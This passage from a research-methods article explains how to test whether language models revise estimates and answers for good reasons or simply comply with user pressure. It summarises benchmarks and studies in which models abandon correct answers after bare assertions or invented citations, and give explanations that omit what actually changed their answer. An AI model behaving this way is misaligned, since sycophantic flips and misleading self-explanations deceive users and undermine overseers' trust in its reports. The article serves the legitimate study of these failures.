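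The upward and downward messages should differ only in their numbers, or in a single word such as "high" or "low". Other differences are easy to introduce by accident. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found one in SycEval, a benchmark that had shown more sycophancy when a user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. In the two mildest versions, only the early objection named an answer. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the late objection, small open models followed the user 14 to 49 points more often, and the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

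Even the placement of an instruction about the reply's format can change how often a model gives in to an objection. On the same 36 questions, moving the instruction from the objection to the original question raised that rate by 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 8 for Qwen3-4B.

The sources quoted in the two directions also need to match. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, found that Gemma3-4B abandoned right answers 36.5 points more often when the user cited an authority than when the user merely expressed doubt. A test that quoted an expert in one direction and a doubtful user in the other would mostly measure the effect of citing an authority. One way to make sources comparable is to state their track records. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the percentage of similar questions an independent source gets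 right, followed by the source's answer. The same wording can be used to push an estimate up or down.

A model may also just prefer low numbers. The researcher can check by asking some copies for the chance of success and others for the chance of failure. If the model gives a 60% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure, the two add up to only 90%. A tendency to answer 5 points too low would explain both figures, and would mean that the model's underlying estimate of success is 65%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used reversed questions, asking models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. Most of the 16 models were reluctant to recommend action, but four mainly preferred to answer "no".

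### Equal strength

Two pieces of evidence can point in opposite directions without being equally strong. If the model's first estimate is worth n₀ earlier tasks and it then sees a random sample of n tasks, the beta distribution gives

correct revision = n / (n₀ + n) × (success rate in the sample − first estimate)

The estimate should move n / (n₀ + n) of the way to the sample's success rate. In the example, n₀ and n are both 10, so it should move halfway, from 70% to 80% after a sample with 90% successes and to 60% after one with 50%.

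The researcher usually doesn't know n₀, because the estimate alone doesn't reveal how much experience it is worth. But n₀ is the same in both copies of the conversation, so the model should move the same share of the distance up as down. The researcher can therefore compare the two directions without deciding how far the model ought to have moved. This rule is exact only for a beta distribution. If the model's prior is concentrated on very easy and very hard tasks, it could reasonably move by different shares. For confidence in a single answer, the researcher should compare changes in log-odds instead, as with the adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' study.

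The neutral challenge shows how much of a revision comes from the challenge itself. Suppose the estimate rises by 5 points after evidence that it was too low, falls by 15 after equally strong evidence that it was too high, and falls by 5 after the neutral challenge. Compared with the neutral challenge, the evidence moved the estimate 10 points each way. The model gives the two kinds of evidence equal weight, but it also lowers its estimate by 5 points whenever someone asks it to reconsider.

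Similarly, in Bui's tests of code review, a vague complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement.

The researcher should send each message in its own copy of the conversation because feedback can persist. In long coding sessions, Bui found that a model sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into its later notes as if it were a verified fact. The researcher should also ask for each estimate several times. Gupta and colleagues took 20 answers to every prompt, because a model that gives in one time in five will seem never to give in if the researcher looks only at its most likely answer.

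### When there is little room to move

An estimate of 0.95 can rise by at most 5 percentage points but can fall by 95. If the estimate carries as much weight as results from ten earlier tasks, ten successes in ten new tasks should raise it to 0.975, while four successes in ten should lower it to 0.675. Both revisions move the estimate halfway to the new success rate, but the first is 2.5 points and the second is 27.5. A researcher who compared the revisions in points would wrongly conclude that a model revising this way had a large bias towards criticism.

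Comparing shares of the distance solves this in principle, but a model that starts at 95% and rounds its estimates to the nearest 5 points can only stay there or jump to 100%. It will seem to have moved either not at all or twice as far as it should.

The researcher could choose weaker evidence of overestimation. Nine successes in ten should lower the estimate from 0.95 to 0.925, matching the 2.5-point rise after ten in ten. Larger samples help a little, since 100 successes in 100 should raise the estimate by 4.5 points and 90 in 100 should lower it by 4.5. But an estimate of 0.95 can rise by at most 5 points, so a few points of ordinary variation between answers could hide the whole effect.

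A good test includes enough hard tasks that many first estimates fall between 30% and 70%. The researcher can also ask the model to estimate how many tasks out of 1,000 it would fail, which makes 95% easier to distinguish from 97.5%. If some estimates are still too close to the ends of the scale, the researcher can exclude them by a rule fixed in advance, such as a cutoff above 90% and below 10%. The rule should remove both the upward and the downward test of an item, and the results then apply only to the middle of the scale.

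Tests that count changed answers also need a starting rate with room to rise or fall. In one of Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-4B changed its answer under pressure only 4.7% of the time before the wording was changed, so new wording could hardly have lowered that rate. With open-ended questions, the starting rate was 35.6%, which left room in both directions.

### Sensitivity and criterion

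The researcher can check whether the revisions made the estimates more accurate by comparing each second estimate with the model's success rate on the remaining tasks in the set. The researcher can also use signal detection theory to tell whether the model distinguishes good reasons from bad ones.

Let H be the share of valid feedback after which the model revises in the suggested direction, and FA (for "false alarm") the share of invalid feedback after which it does so. The researcher has to decide in advance how large a change counts, perhaps 5 points. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Then

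sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Sensitivity (d′) is zero if the model revises equally often after valid and invalid feedback. The criterion (c) measures its general readiness to revise. A positive c means that the model tends to keep its answer, and a negative c means that it tends to revise. A model that revises after 80% of valid feedback has a d′ of 1.68 if it revises after 20% of invalid feedback, and a d′ of 0 if it revises after 80% of invalid feedback.

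Bui uses two simpler measures. He defined them for agents that repair or break their work after criticism, but they apply equally well to estimates:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − FA) + H) / 2

expected error cost = (cost of a needless revision × FA + cost of a missed one × (1 − H)) / 2

The last column of this table assumes that a needless revision costs 3 and a missed one costs 1:

| Revises after valid feedback | Revises after invalid feedback | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy | Expected error cost |
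|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 4.6% | 1.68 | +0.84 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 0% | 0% | Undefined | Undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that ignores all feedback has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, because it is right about all the invalid feedback and wrong about all the valid feedback. A model that follows all feedback also scores 0.5.

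The models in the top two rows are equally good at telling valid feedback from invalid, but the second is more cautious. Its balanced accuracy is lower, but so is its cost, because needless revisions are weighted so heavily here. Which model is better depends on the use, whereas a higher d′ means better judgement of feedback at any level of caution.

Bui gave four models 476 hints each about difficult academic questions, half pointing out a real error and half challenging a right answer. Telling the models to be more stubborn made them resist more of both the mistaken and the valid hints. Having them write notes before the hint raised balanced accuracy by 6 or 7 points on each model, so it did more than make them stubborn.

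All of those hints were criticisms, though. To test whether a model treats criticism and support alike, the researcher has to calculate H and FA separately for each direction. Suppose a model revises its estimate after 80% of valid criticisms and 20% of invalid ones, but raises it only 20% of the time when told it is too low, with or without evidence. Its d′ is 1.68 for downward feedback and 0 for upward feedback. Pooling the two gives 0.84, which suggests mediocre judgement in both directions and hides that the model doesn't distinguish upward feedback with evidence from upward feedback without it.

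Dong and colleagues apply the same measures to a different decision, whether an AI agent should act. On a benchmark of when to use software tools, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma rarely used a tool even when it should have, and Phi used one on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have. Telling both models to use tools more often would help gemma but harm Phi.

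Dong and colleagues' test, FlipAct, is a good example of matching. Each group of four questions combines two tools with two situations, such as a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Each tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, so a model can't do well just by favouring one tool or always saying yes. They also made four models readier to act without significantly changing their sensitivity, which supports treating readiness and sensitivity as separate traits.

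A test with only one kind of case can miss a large shift in the criterion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check another assistant's recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. They varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the share of correct recommendations that the most affected model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. If the test had included only flawed recommendations, all five models would have looked nearly perfect.

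### How three benchmarks count a change

SycEval, SycoBench-600 and FIGS all distinguish warranted from unwarranted changes in some way, but they score them differently:

| What the model does | SycEval | SycoBench-600 | FIGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer under pressure | Sycophancy ("regressive") | Lowers the score if the user suggested a wrong answer | Failure |
| Corrects a wrong answer after a valid challenge | Sycophancy ("progressive") | Raises the score | Pass |
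| Keeps a wrong answer despite a valid challenge | Not sycophancy | Lowers the score | Failure |

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions in mathematics and medicine and then argued against their answers, right or wrong. Its overall sycophancy rate counts every changed answer, whether the original was right or wrong, so a model that never changed an answer would get the best possible score. *BASIL* (2025) raises a related objection to counting changed answers. A prompt meant to bring out sycophancy may contain real evidence, and changing the answer may then be rational.

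The rates are also shares of all replies, which mixes up a model's knowledge with its behaviour. Suppose two models correct every wrong answer when challenged, but one is wrong at first on 10% of questions and the other on 40%. Their progressive rates will be 10% and 40%, although they respond to correction in the same way. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test on engineering problems, separates knowledge from behaviour better. When a student insists that a correct solution is mistaken, the clearest evidence of sycophancy comes from problems the model had solved by itself, because on the others it may not know the answer.

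Pulipaka and colleagues criticise SycEval for giving warranted and unwarranted changes of answer the same label, though they acknowledge that it also reports the two separately. They repeated its procedure on 400 questions with GPT-5.6-Luna, using rebuttals that contained a made-up citation. With GPT-4o as the grader, 93 replies counted as sycophantic, and in 46 of them the model had changed a wrong answer to a right one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same replies, the sycophantic total fell from 93 to 40, so more than half of the apparent sycophancy depended on the grader.

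The FIGS judge, another language model, cleared 20 of those 40. Pulipaka and colleagues read all 20 and found that in 11 the model had kept a right answer and Gemini had misgraded it. They classed the other nine as valid corrections. But the rebuttals relied on made-up citations, so a model that believed one and happened to reach the right answer may have been compliant. To tell whether a change was warranted, a researcher has to look at the feedback as well as the final answer.

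Counting only changes from a right answer to a wrong one would avoid treating corrections as errors, but a model could still get a perfect score by never changing its answers.

Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tested both directions with 600 multiple-choice questions. If the model's first answer is right, the user expresses doubt, cites an authority or suggests a wrong option. If it is wrong, the user suggests the right option. The main score is

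selectivity = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion

This is the same as balanced accuracy on a different scale, since balanced accuracy equals (1 + selectivity) / 2. Nee and colleagues reanalysed Sinha's results for seven models and tested three more. Treating corrections as H and abandoned answers as FA also gives d′ and c:

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Selectivity (points) | d′ | c |
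|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% | 71.6 | 2.2 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 19.4% | 62.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 4.7% | 54.3 | 1.9 | +0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% | 52.2 | 2.9 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 | 1.3 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.6% | 62.2% | 13.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8% | 49.9% | −14.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

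SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion. In a test with only correct suggestions, it would have had the best score of all.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but Gemini accepted both kinds less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest d′ but only the fourth-highest selectivity. Its d′ isn't very reliable, because it corrected all but one of about 450 wrong answers, and a second failure would have lowered it by about 0.2.

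If no failures had occurred, d′ would have been infinite. Researchers usually avoid this, as Chen and colleagues did, with a log-linear correction that adds 0.5 to the number of revisions and 1 to the number of opportunities. The correction works best with equal numbers of valid and invalid cases. SmolLM3-3B had about 1,230 right answers to abandon and 570 wrong ones to fix, so the correction would give it a d′ of about −0.2, even though it responded to all suggestions the same way.

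Like jbarnes850's test, SycoBench-600 gives correct suggestions only after wrong answers, so a model could score fairly high by accepting any suggestion when it is unsure. Its expressions of doubt and appeals to authority come only after right answers, so they test only whether a model resists pressure to change a right answer.

FIGS has separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence, and a language model judges whole conversations against them. This makes it better suited to realistic cases. In one example, a manager insists without evidence that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model being tested should keep saying that this is unproven. If the manager then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the tested model should change its view.

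Pulipaka and colleagues took the 55 scenarios that call for updating and scored them with another benchmark's method, which counts every change of side as a flip. It counted a flip in 25 of them. But in their main tests, no model broke the rule about updating under either of two system prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, models broke the rule about resisting pressure in a third of the sycophancy scenarios on average. Either all eight models are excellent at updating or the evidence in these scenarios was too easy to accept. Either way, differences in FIGS scores mostly reflect resistance and other kinds of sycophancy, and we can learn little from them about which model updates best.

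### How many items the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a model revises further downwards than upwards. Each item gives a pair of revisions, one in each direction, expressed as shares of the distance the evidence suggests. The researcher subtracts one from the other and averages the differences. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest difference of interest)²

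The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect an average difference of 0.05 when the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the researcher needs 7.85 × 16, or about 126 pairs. Testing valid feedback, invalid feedback and a neutral challenge requires five follow-up estimates per item, or 630 in all.

The standard deviation should come from a small pilot study. If it were 0.30 instead of 0.20, the test would need 283 pairs. With a standard deviation of 0.20, detecting a difference of 0.025 would take about 500 pairs.

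The same 126 items would give less precise estimates of d′. If the model revises after 80% of valid feedback and 20% of invalid feedback in one direction, the 95% interval for its d′ in that direction runs from about 1.3 to 2.0. That interval excludes zero but is too wide to rank models with similar d′ values.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. The 600 questions in SycoBench-600 come from only 272 basic questions, and each appears with three wordings of the feedback. Nee and colleagues therefore resampled whole groups of related questions to calculate their intervals. If the results for three wordings of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs 252 pairs (84 items with three wordings each) instead of 126 (one wording per item).

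A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model treats the two directions equally, because the test may have been too small. To show that any difference is smaller than 0.05, the researcher needs an equivalence test. With the same standard deviation and no true difference, about 138 pairs give an 80% chance of showing this. Gupta and colleagues used an equivalence test when they reported that a change had no effect.

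### Real feedback is mostly critical

Users are more likely to complain about failures than to report successes. One might therefore object that a balanced test is unrealistic, and that developers should test models on the feedback they will actually get.

A balanced test can mislead as a forecast of performance, because a model that handles criticism badly and support well could get a respectable average score and still do badly with users who are mostly critical. But a realistic test is a poor way to find out how a model handles each kind of feedback. If 90% of real feedback is critical, a researcher would need 1,260 messages to get 126 supportive ones. If all of it is critical, the test cannot show whether the model can recognise that it has underestimated itself, however many messages are used.

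The researcher can measure the model's response to each kind of feedback in a balanced test and then weight the results by how common each kind is in use. Bui's study of reports and calculations shows how much the weights matter. He used 75 trials in which a mistaken user criticised a good draft and 25 in which a user correctly pointed out a flaw. The bottom two rows of this table apply his measured rates to other mixtures:

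| Share of the criticism that is valid | Good final drafts, standard models | Good final drafts, models with notes written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (as in the study) | 58% | 89% |
| 75% | 83% | 91% |
| 100% | 96% | 92% |

The notes help a lot if most criticism is mistaken and a little if most of it is valid. If all of it were valid, they might do slight harm, although that difference comes from a single draft. A developer who knows how often users are right can choose the relevant row, but only because Bui measured both kinds of response.

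This weighting works only if models respond to real users as they do to test messages, and they may not. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a comparison in which model rankings from a scripted benchmark and from a replay of realistic conversations had a correlation of −0.56. The result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), but it doesn't suggest that the scripted ranking predicts the realistic one. A developer should check a forecast from a balanced test against a sample of real conversations before relying on it.

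## How can better calibration be told from compliance?

Even a symmetric test can't distinguish a well-calibrated model from an obedient one if all the feedback is true. Take the model that gives itself a 70% chance on every coding task but would solve 90% of the easy set and 50% of the hard set. A user tells it, without giving evidence, that 70% is too low for the easy tasks and too high for the hard ones. If the model complies by moving 20 points in whichever direction the user suggests, it will end up at 90% and 50%, which match its actual success rates.

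With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the model's Brier score also improves, from 0.21 to 0.17, and its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.74. The user supplied all of the information behind these gains, so the better discrimination is not evidence, as it usually would be, that the model has learned something about the tasks. Similarly, the models in LADDER "estimated" their accuracy perfectly by repeating figures the researchers had given them.

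### False feedback

The simplest control is to make some of the feedback false. This is what happens to the compliant model:

| Feedback | Estimate on easy tasks (90% solved) | Estimate on hard tasks (50% solved) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| All true | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| All false | 50% | 90% | 0.33 |

The signed gap is zero in all three rows, so the researcher has to look at the two sets separately. The most useful case is an easy task on which the user says the estimate was too high. The estimate was actually too low, so a compliant model increases the error by lowering it further.

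But obeying a bare hint can be reasonable. In this example, full obedience improves the Brier score if more than 75% of the hints are true, and users who correct an estimate may well be right that often. (At exactly 75%, the best response is to move half as far, to 80% or 60%.) The prompt should therefore include either the hints' reliability or evidence that the model can check them against. For example, the user could say "you overestimated" and paste in a random sample of ten results, nine of them successes. With the Beta(7,3) prior, the estimate should rise from 0.70 to 0.80, so a model that lowers its estimate is following the user instead of the results.

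Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, varied evidence and pressure separately. They wrote 36 scenarios, each with a claim to judge, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. Some versions added a relevant fact, some added a request from someone who wanted a particular conclusion, some added both and some neither. The evidence and pressure favoured the claim in half of the scenarios and opposed it in the other half. The models gave a probability, a choice (support, oppose or uncertain) and a recommended action. For each kind of response, the two effects are

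evidence effect = average change from adding evidence, with and without pressure

pressure effect = average change from adding pressure, with and without evidence

A positive number means that the response moved in the direction that the evidence or pressure favoured. Probabilities are in percentage points, while the other two responses use a scale from −1 to 1:

| Model | Response | Evidence effect | Pressure effect |
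|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Probability | +5.6 | +0.6 |
| | Choice | +0.35 | +0.12 |
| | Action | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probability | +0.6 | −8.6 |
| | Choice | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| | Action | +0.07 | −0.02 |

Qwen's choices followed evidence more than pressure, but its recommended actions followed pressure and not evidence. A researcher who asked only for its judgement would have missed this. (Several of these figures are uncertain, and the interval for Qwen's +5.6 includes zero.)

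Llama's evidence effect of +0.6 is an average of effects in opposite directions. Llama tended to raise its probability for a claim when given evidence for it, but often did the same when given evidence against it. If every scenario had used supporting evidence, Llama would have seemed to respond sensibly.

Guo and Cui also simulated responses with known causes. When the pressure went in only one direction, they could no longer separate following the pressure from a general shift that had nothing to do with its direction. With false feedback in both directions, the two are easy to separate:

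compliance = (change after "too low" − change after "too high") / 2

general shift = (change after "too low" + change after "too high") / 2

If a model raises its estimate by 4 points when a user falsely says it is too low, and lowers it by 12 when the user falsely says it is too high, two effects are present. The model complies by moving 8 points in the direction the user suggests, and it also lowers its estimate by 4 points whichever correction the user gives.

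A model can have a small average response to pressure and still be unsteady. When Guo and Cui told Gemma3-12B to resist pressure, the effect of pressure on its probabilities fell by 9.0 points, but the size of its movements, ignoring direction, rose by 6.7. It had started to move against the pressure. A model that raises its estimate because someone called it too high is no better calibrated than one that lowers it for the same reason, so researchers should report the size of the movements as well as their average.

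The measured effect of pressure also depends on the comparison message. For Qwen's actions, the effect was +0.26 compared with an inert message, but −0.04 compared with one that encouraged the model to judge by the evidence. A request to "think about the evidence" is therefore a poor neutral challenge. Repeating each prompt also matters, because Llama's answers to an identical prompt had a typical standard deviation of 11.6 points, more than its pressure effect.

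These are small models. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models, including two versions of GPT-6. For each model, they used questions that it answered the same way four times, with up to 150 that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to the questions the model had got right and for the right answer to those it had got wrong, using the same words in both cases. The user simply disagreed, claimed authority, repeated the demand or cited a textbook.

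| Model | Gave in to a wrong user | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

Llama also gave in 96% to 100% of the time when the user was right, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a test with only true corrections. A neutral request to double-check made it abandon only 4% of its right answers, so instability alone doesn't explain why it gave in.

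The user cited real textbooks when right and invented ones when wrong, so the citations should have helped a model that knew the books tell good corrections from bad ones. But compared with plain disagreement, citations made four of the seven models worse at telling them apart and five more likely to give in. Stronger wording, which adds no information, made only one model clearly more likely to give in and made both GPT-6 models less likely to.

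Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up when re-examined. When the user claimed authority, Llama abandoned 11% of its right answers, down from 97%, but it also corrected only 38% of its wrong ones, down from 99%. The instruction still helped somewhat, raising Llama's balanced accuracy from 0.51 to about 0.64. GPT-6 Luna, which was already fairly selective, became more reluctant to change its answers but no better at choosing when to change them.

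A model could get a positive d′ just by giving in whenever it is unsure, a weakness shared with SycoBench-600. For numerical estimates, a researcher can avoid this problem by giving true and false feedback on the same item in separate copies of the conversation.

Models that give in to users when answering questions may not do so when taking actions. In a second experiment, the same models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system had verified the user. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. The models had a clear rule and could check whether the user was verified, so a model that gives in to bare assertions may still use good evidence when it has some.

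### Changing the source and the audience

A model that follows a user's false claim may do so to please the user or because it treats the claim as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried to find out which in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by changing who made the claim and who would see the answer.

Researchers gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), and kept for each model the questions it answered correctly. They then added a sentence saying that the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources endorsed a plausible wrong answer, or they had a lookup tool return that answer. The models followed the user more often than the friend, but followed credible sources much more often than the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong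 answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

The researchers also described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the figure rose. This is what a good reasoner would do, even though the suggested answer was always wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, the model is 90% sure of its answer and gives the suggested one a 5% chance, and the source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. Bayes' rule then raises the chance of the suggested answer to

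| Source's accuracy | Chance that the suggested answer is right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% |

These figures are somewhat too high if real sources tend to make plausible mistakes. The model should switch only for the most reliable source. If it switches then, it will be wrong but not compliant, because it had good reason to switch. Shapira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a revision by the information the model had, not by whether the new answer was right.

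To test the role of approval, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. Both versions said the score depended only on factual accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. The researchers also checked that the models had understood the instruction, and gave them a second task in which the best choice depended on who received the response.

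This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience, but weaker evidence that approval has nothing to do with the behaviour. Training on human ratings could have taught a model to defer to users in general, and that habit might persist even when nobody will see the answer. Telling the models that only accuracy counted may also have reduced any attempt to please the user in the visible version. And the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend, so the source of the claim still made some difference.

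Shapira and colleagues next added questions that the models had got wrong, with suggestions of the right answer, so that half of the suggestions were correct. The models adopted the user's suggestion and a credible source's suggestion at these rates:

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

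A test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus 5 by a wide margin. But Opus 5 also rejected most of the suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. If we treat the credible source's suggestions as valid feedback and the user's as invalid, d′ is only about 0.2 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Sonnet 5. By this rough measure, the model that looks more sycophantic made the greater distinction between sources. (It measures sensitivity to the source and not to the truth, and Sonnet 5's 98% is close to the ceiling.)

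Instructions that mentioned only the user reduced sycophancy but also made models less willing to follow credible sources. An intervention on the internal activity of two small open models had the same two effects. The drop in sycophancy was closely correlated with the drop in following credible sources, at 0.87 for the four Claude and GPT models and 0.90 for the open ones.

The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that seemed to contribute most to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and new wording. The models did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a credible source gave them the right one, although the researchers hadn't used any such cases to choose the weights.

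When they chose the weights again using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights, but not all.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that follows a user's false claim is giving the claim more weight as evidence than it deserves. This fits the definition of compliance used here, which is revising whether or not there is reason to, and doesn't require a wish to please. But it makes compliance a matter of degree. A user's word is usually some evidence, so the question is how far a revision goes beyond what that word justifies.

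In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) rewarded a model for giving answers that were more common among its own responses than it had predicted in those responses. The share of answers it changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These are large improvements, but the figures alone can't show whether the model still accepts a good correction.

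A researcher could attribute the same statement, such as "an estimate of 70% is too high for these tasks", to a user, another model or a checker whose track record is given. Larger revisions for more reliable sources suggest that the model is weighing evidence, while equal revisions for every source suggest that it is ignoring reliability. If it revises only when the user will see the answer, it is probably seeking approval.

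### Removing the speaker

Some of the effect may come from the words alone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* tested this by deleting the speaker altogether. Six small open models answered a question, then saw the line "The answer is X" six times, with nobody saying it, and answered again. This is how often they abandoned a right answer when X was wrong:

| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
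|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six statements of an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six statements with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The expert panel raised the rate by 69 points compared with the request to double-check, and the statements with no speaker raised it by 56. About four fifths of the apparent deference to experts therefore remained when there were no experts. The statements were slightly less effective when attributed to numbered people than when attributed to nobody.

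The text had a similar effect when it was true. Unattributed statements of the right answer led models to correct 63.1% of their wrong answers, so the models weren't especially susceptible to misinformation. But some of the effect may just be disruption. When the six lines repeated a right answer the models had already given, they still abandoned it 25.7% of the time.

The models took some account of where the text seemed to come from. In a separate test, two of them abandoned 97% of their right answers when the statements had no label and 52% when the statements were labeled an "unrelated random string". A good reasoner would give a random string no weight, so 52% is still far too high.

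*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* measured models' confidence from token probabilities and found that it moved with their answers. On the questions where models abandoned a right answer, they had initially given it a 90% chance on average, and they ended up 92% confident in a wrong one. A researcher who looked only at their final confidence would see no sign of doubt.

Asking a model why it changed its answer doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, models usually justified a change by discussing the question and didn't mention the inserted lines. Most of the larger models that Basta and colleagues tested did cite the user's message as a reason, but Ministral 8B's explanations gave the message no role in 30.5% of the cases where the model had abandoned a right answer.

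As a control for numerical estimates, a researcher can compare the effect of an unattributed line such as "The success rate is 50%" with the effect of the same line from a user. If both move the estimate equally, the effect comes from the number and not from the user. Adding a version that labels the number as random would show whether the model can ignore a number it has no reason to use.

### Comparison with Bayes' rule

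None of these controls gives the correct size of a revision. One way to get it is to ask the model for all the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues asked models how likely an outcome X was, and how likely some evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. The correct estimate after seeing E is then

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

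Researchers asked the model for its own estimate of P(X | E) in three versions of the prompt. One gave only the evidence, another added that a named person believed X, and the third added that the user believed X. The descriptive measure is the change in the estimate's log-odds between versions, and the normative measure is the change in its distance from the Bayesian answer.

Anyone's opinion might be evidence, so attributing the opinion to a named person provides a useful control. If the model's estimate moves further when the same opinion comes from the user, that extra shift is a better sign of sycophancy than the total shift. With the simplest way of asking, the extra shift was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move an estimate from 50% to about 52%. For the smallest Llama model it was 1.16, which would move an estimate from 50% to 76%.

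Compliance can look like better calibration under the normative measure. Suppose a model says X has a 40% chance of being true, and the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if X is true and a 30% chance if X is false. The Bayesian answer is then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If the model says 45% after seeing the evidence and 55% after also hearing the user's opinion, its error falls from 12 percentage points to 2, even though it was only agreeing with the user.

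In the study, the user's opinion usually brought models closer to the Bayesian answer when they had updated too little on the evidence, but took them further away when they had updated too much. This follows almost from arithmetic, since the opinion always supported X and pushed estimates upwards. But it shows why a smaller error after feedback doesn't by itself rule out compliance.

Both measures rely only on the probabilities a model gives. A model could give a prior of 40% for events that happen 80% of the time, update it perfectly and have no Bayesian error. The probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked models how many times out of ten they would predict X, instead of asking for a probability, the average error before any opinion was given rose from 0.31 to 0.43. Correcting only the priors against real outcomes increased the error, because the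 models' later estimates no longer matched the corrected priors. Adjusting the later estimates as well reduced the error.

The Bayesian answer in *BASIL* also gives no weight to anyone's opinion. If the user knows something about the question, a good model should move towards the user's view, but the normative measure may count this as an error. A researcher testing feedback on estimates could ask the model how often this user would say "too high" when the estimate is too high and when it isn't. If the model gives the same frequency for both, the feedback is no reason to revise by the model's own estimates, and revising anyway is inconsistent as well as compliant.

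### Signalling what the researcher wants

The prompt can suggest an answer even when the feedback doesn't. Psychologists and economists have the same problem with people, who may guess what an experimenter hopes to find and try to help. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, addressed this by giving explicit hints in both directions. About 19,000 people took part in 11 standard economic tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some read that the researchers expected people given these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected them to do less. If the explicit hints are stronger than any hidden in the design, what people would do without any hint lies between the two results.

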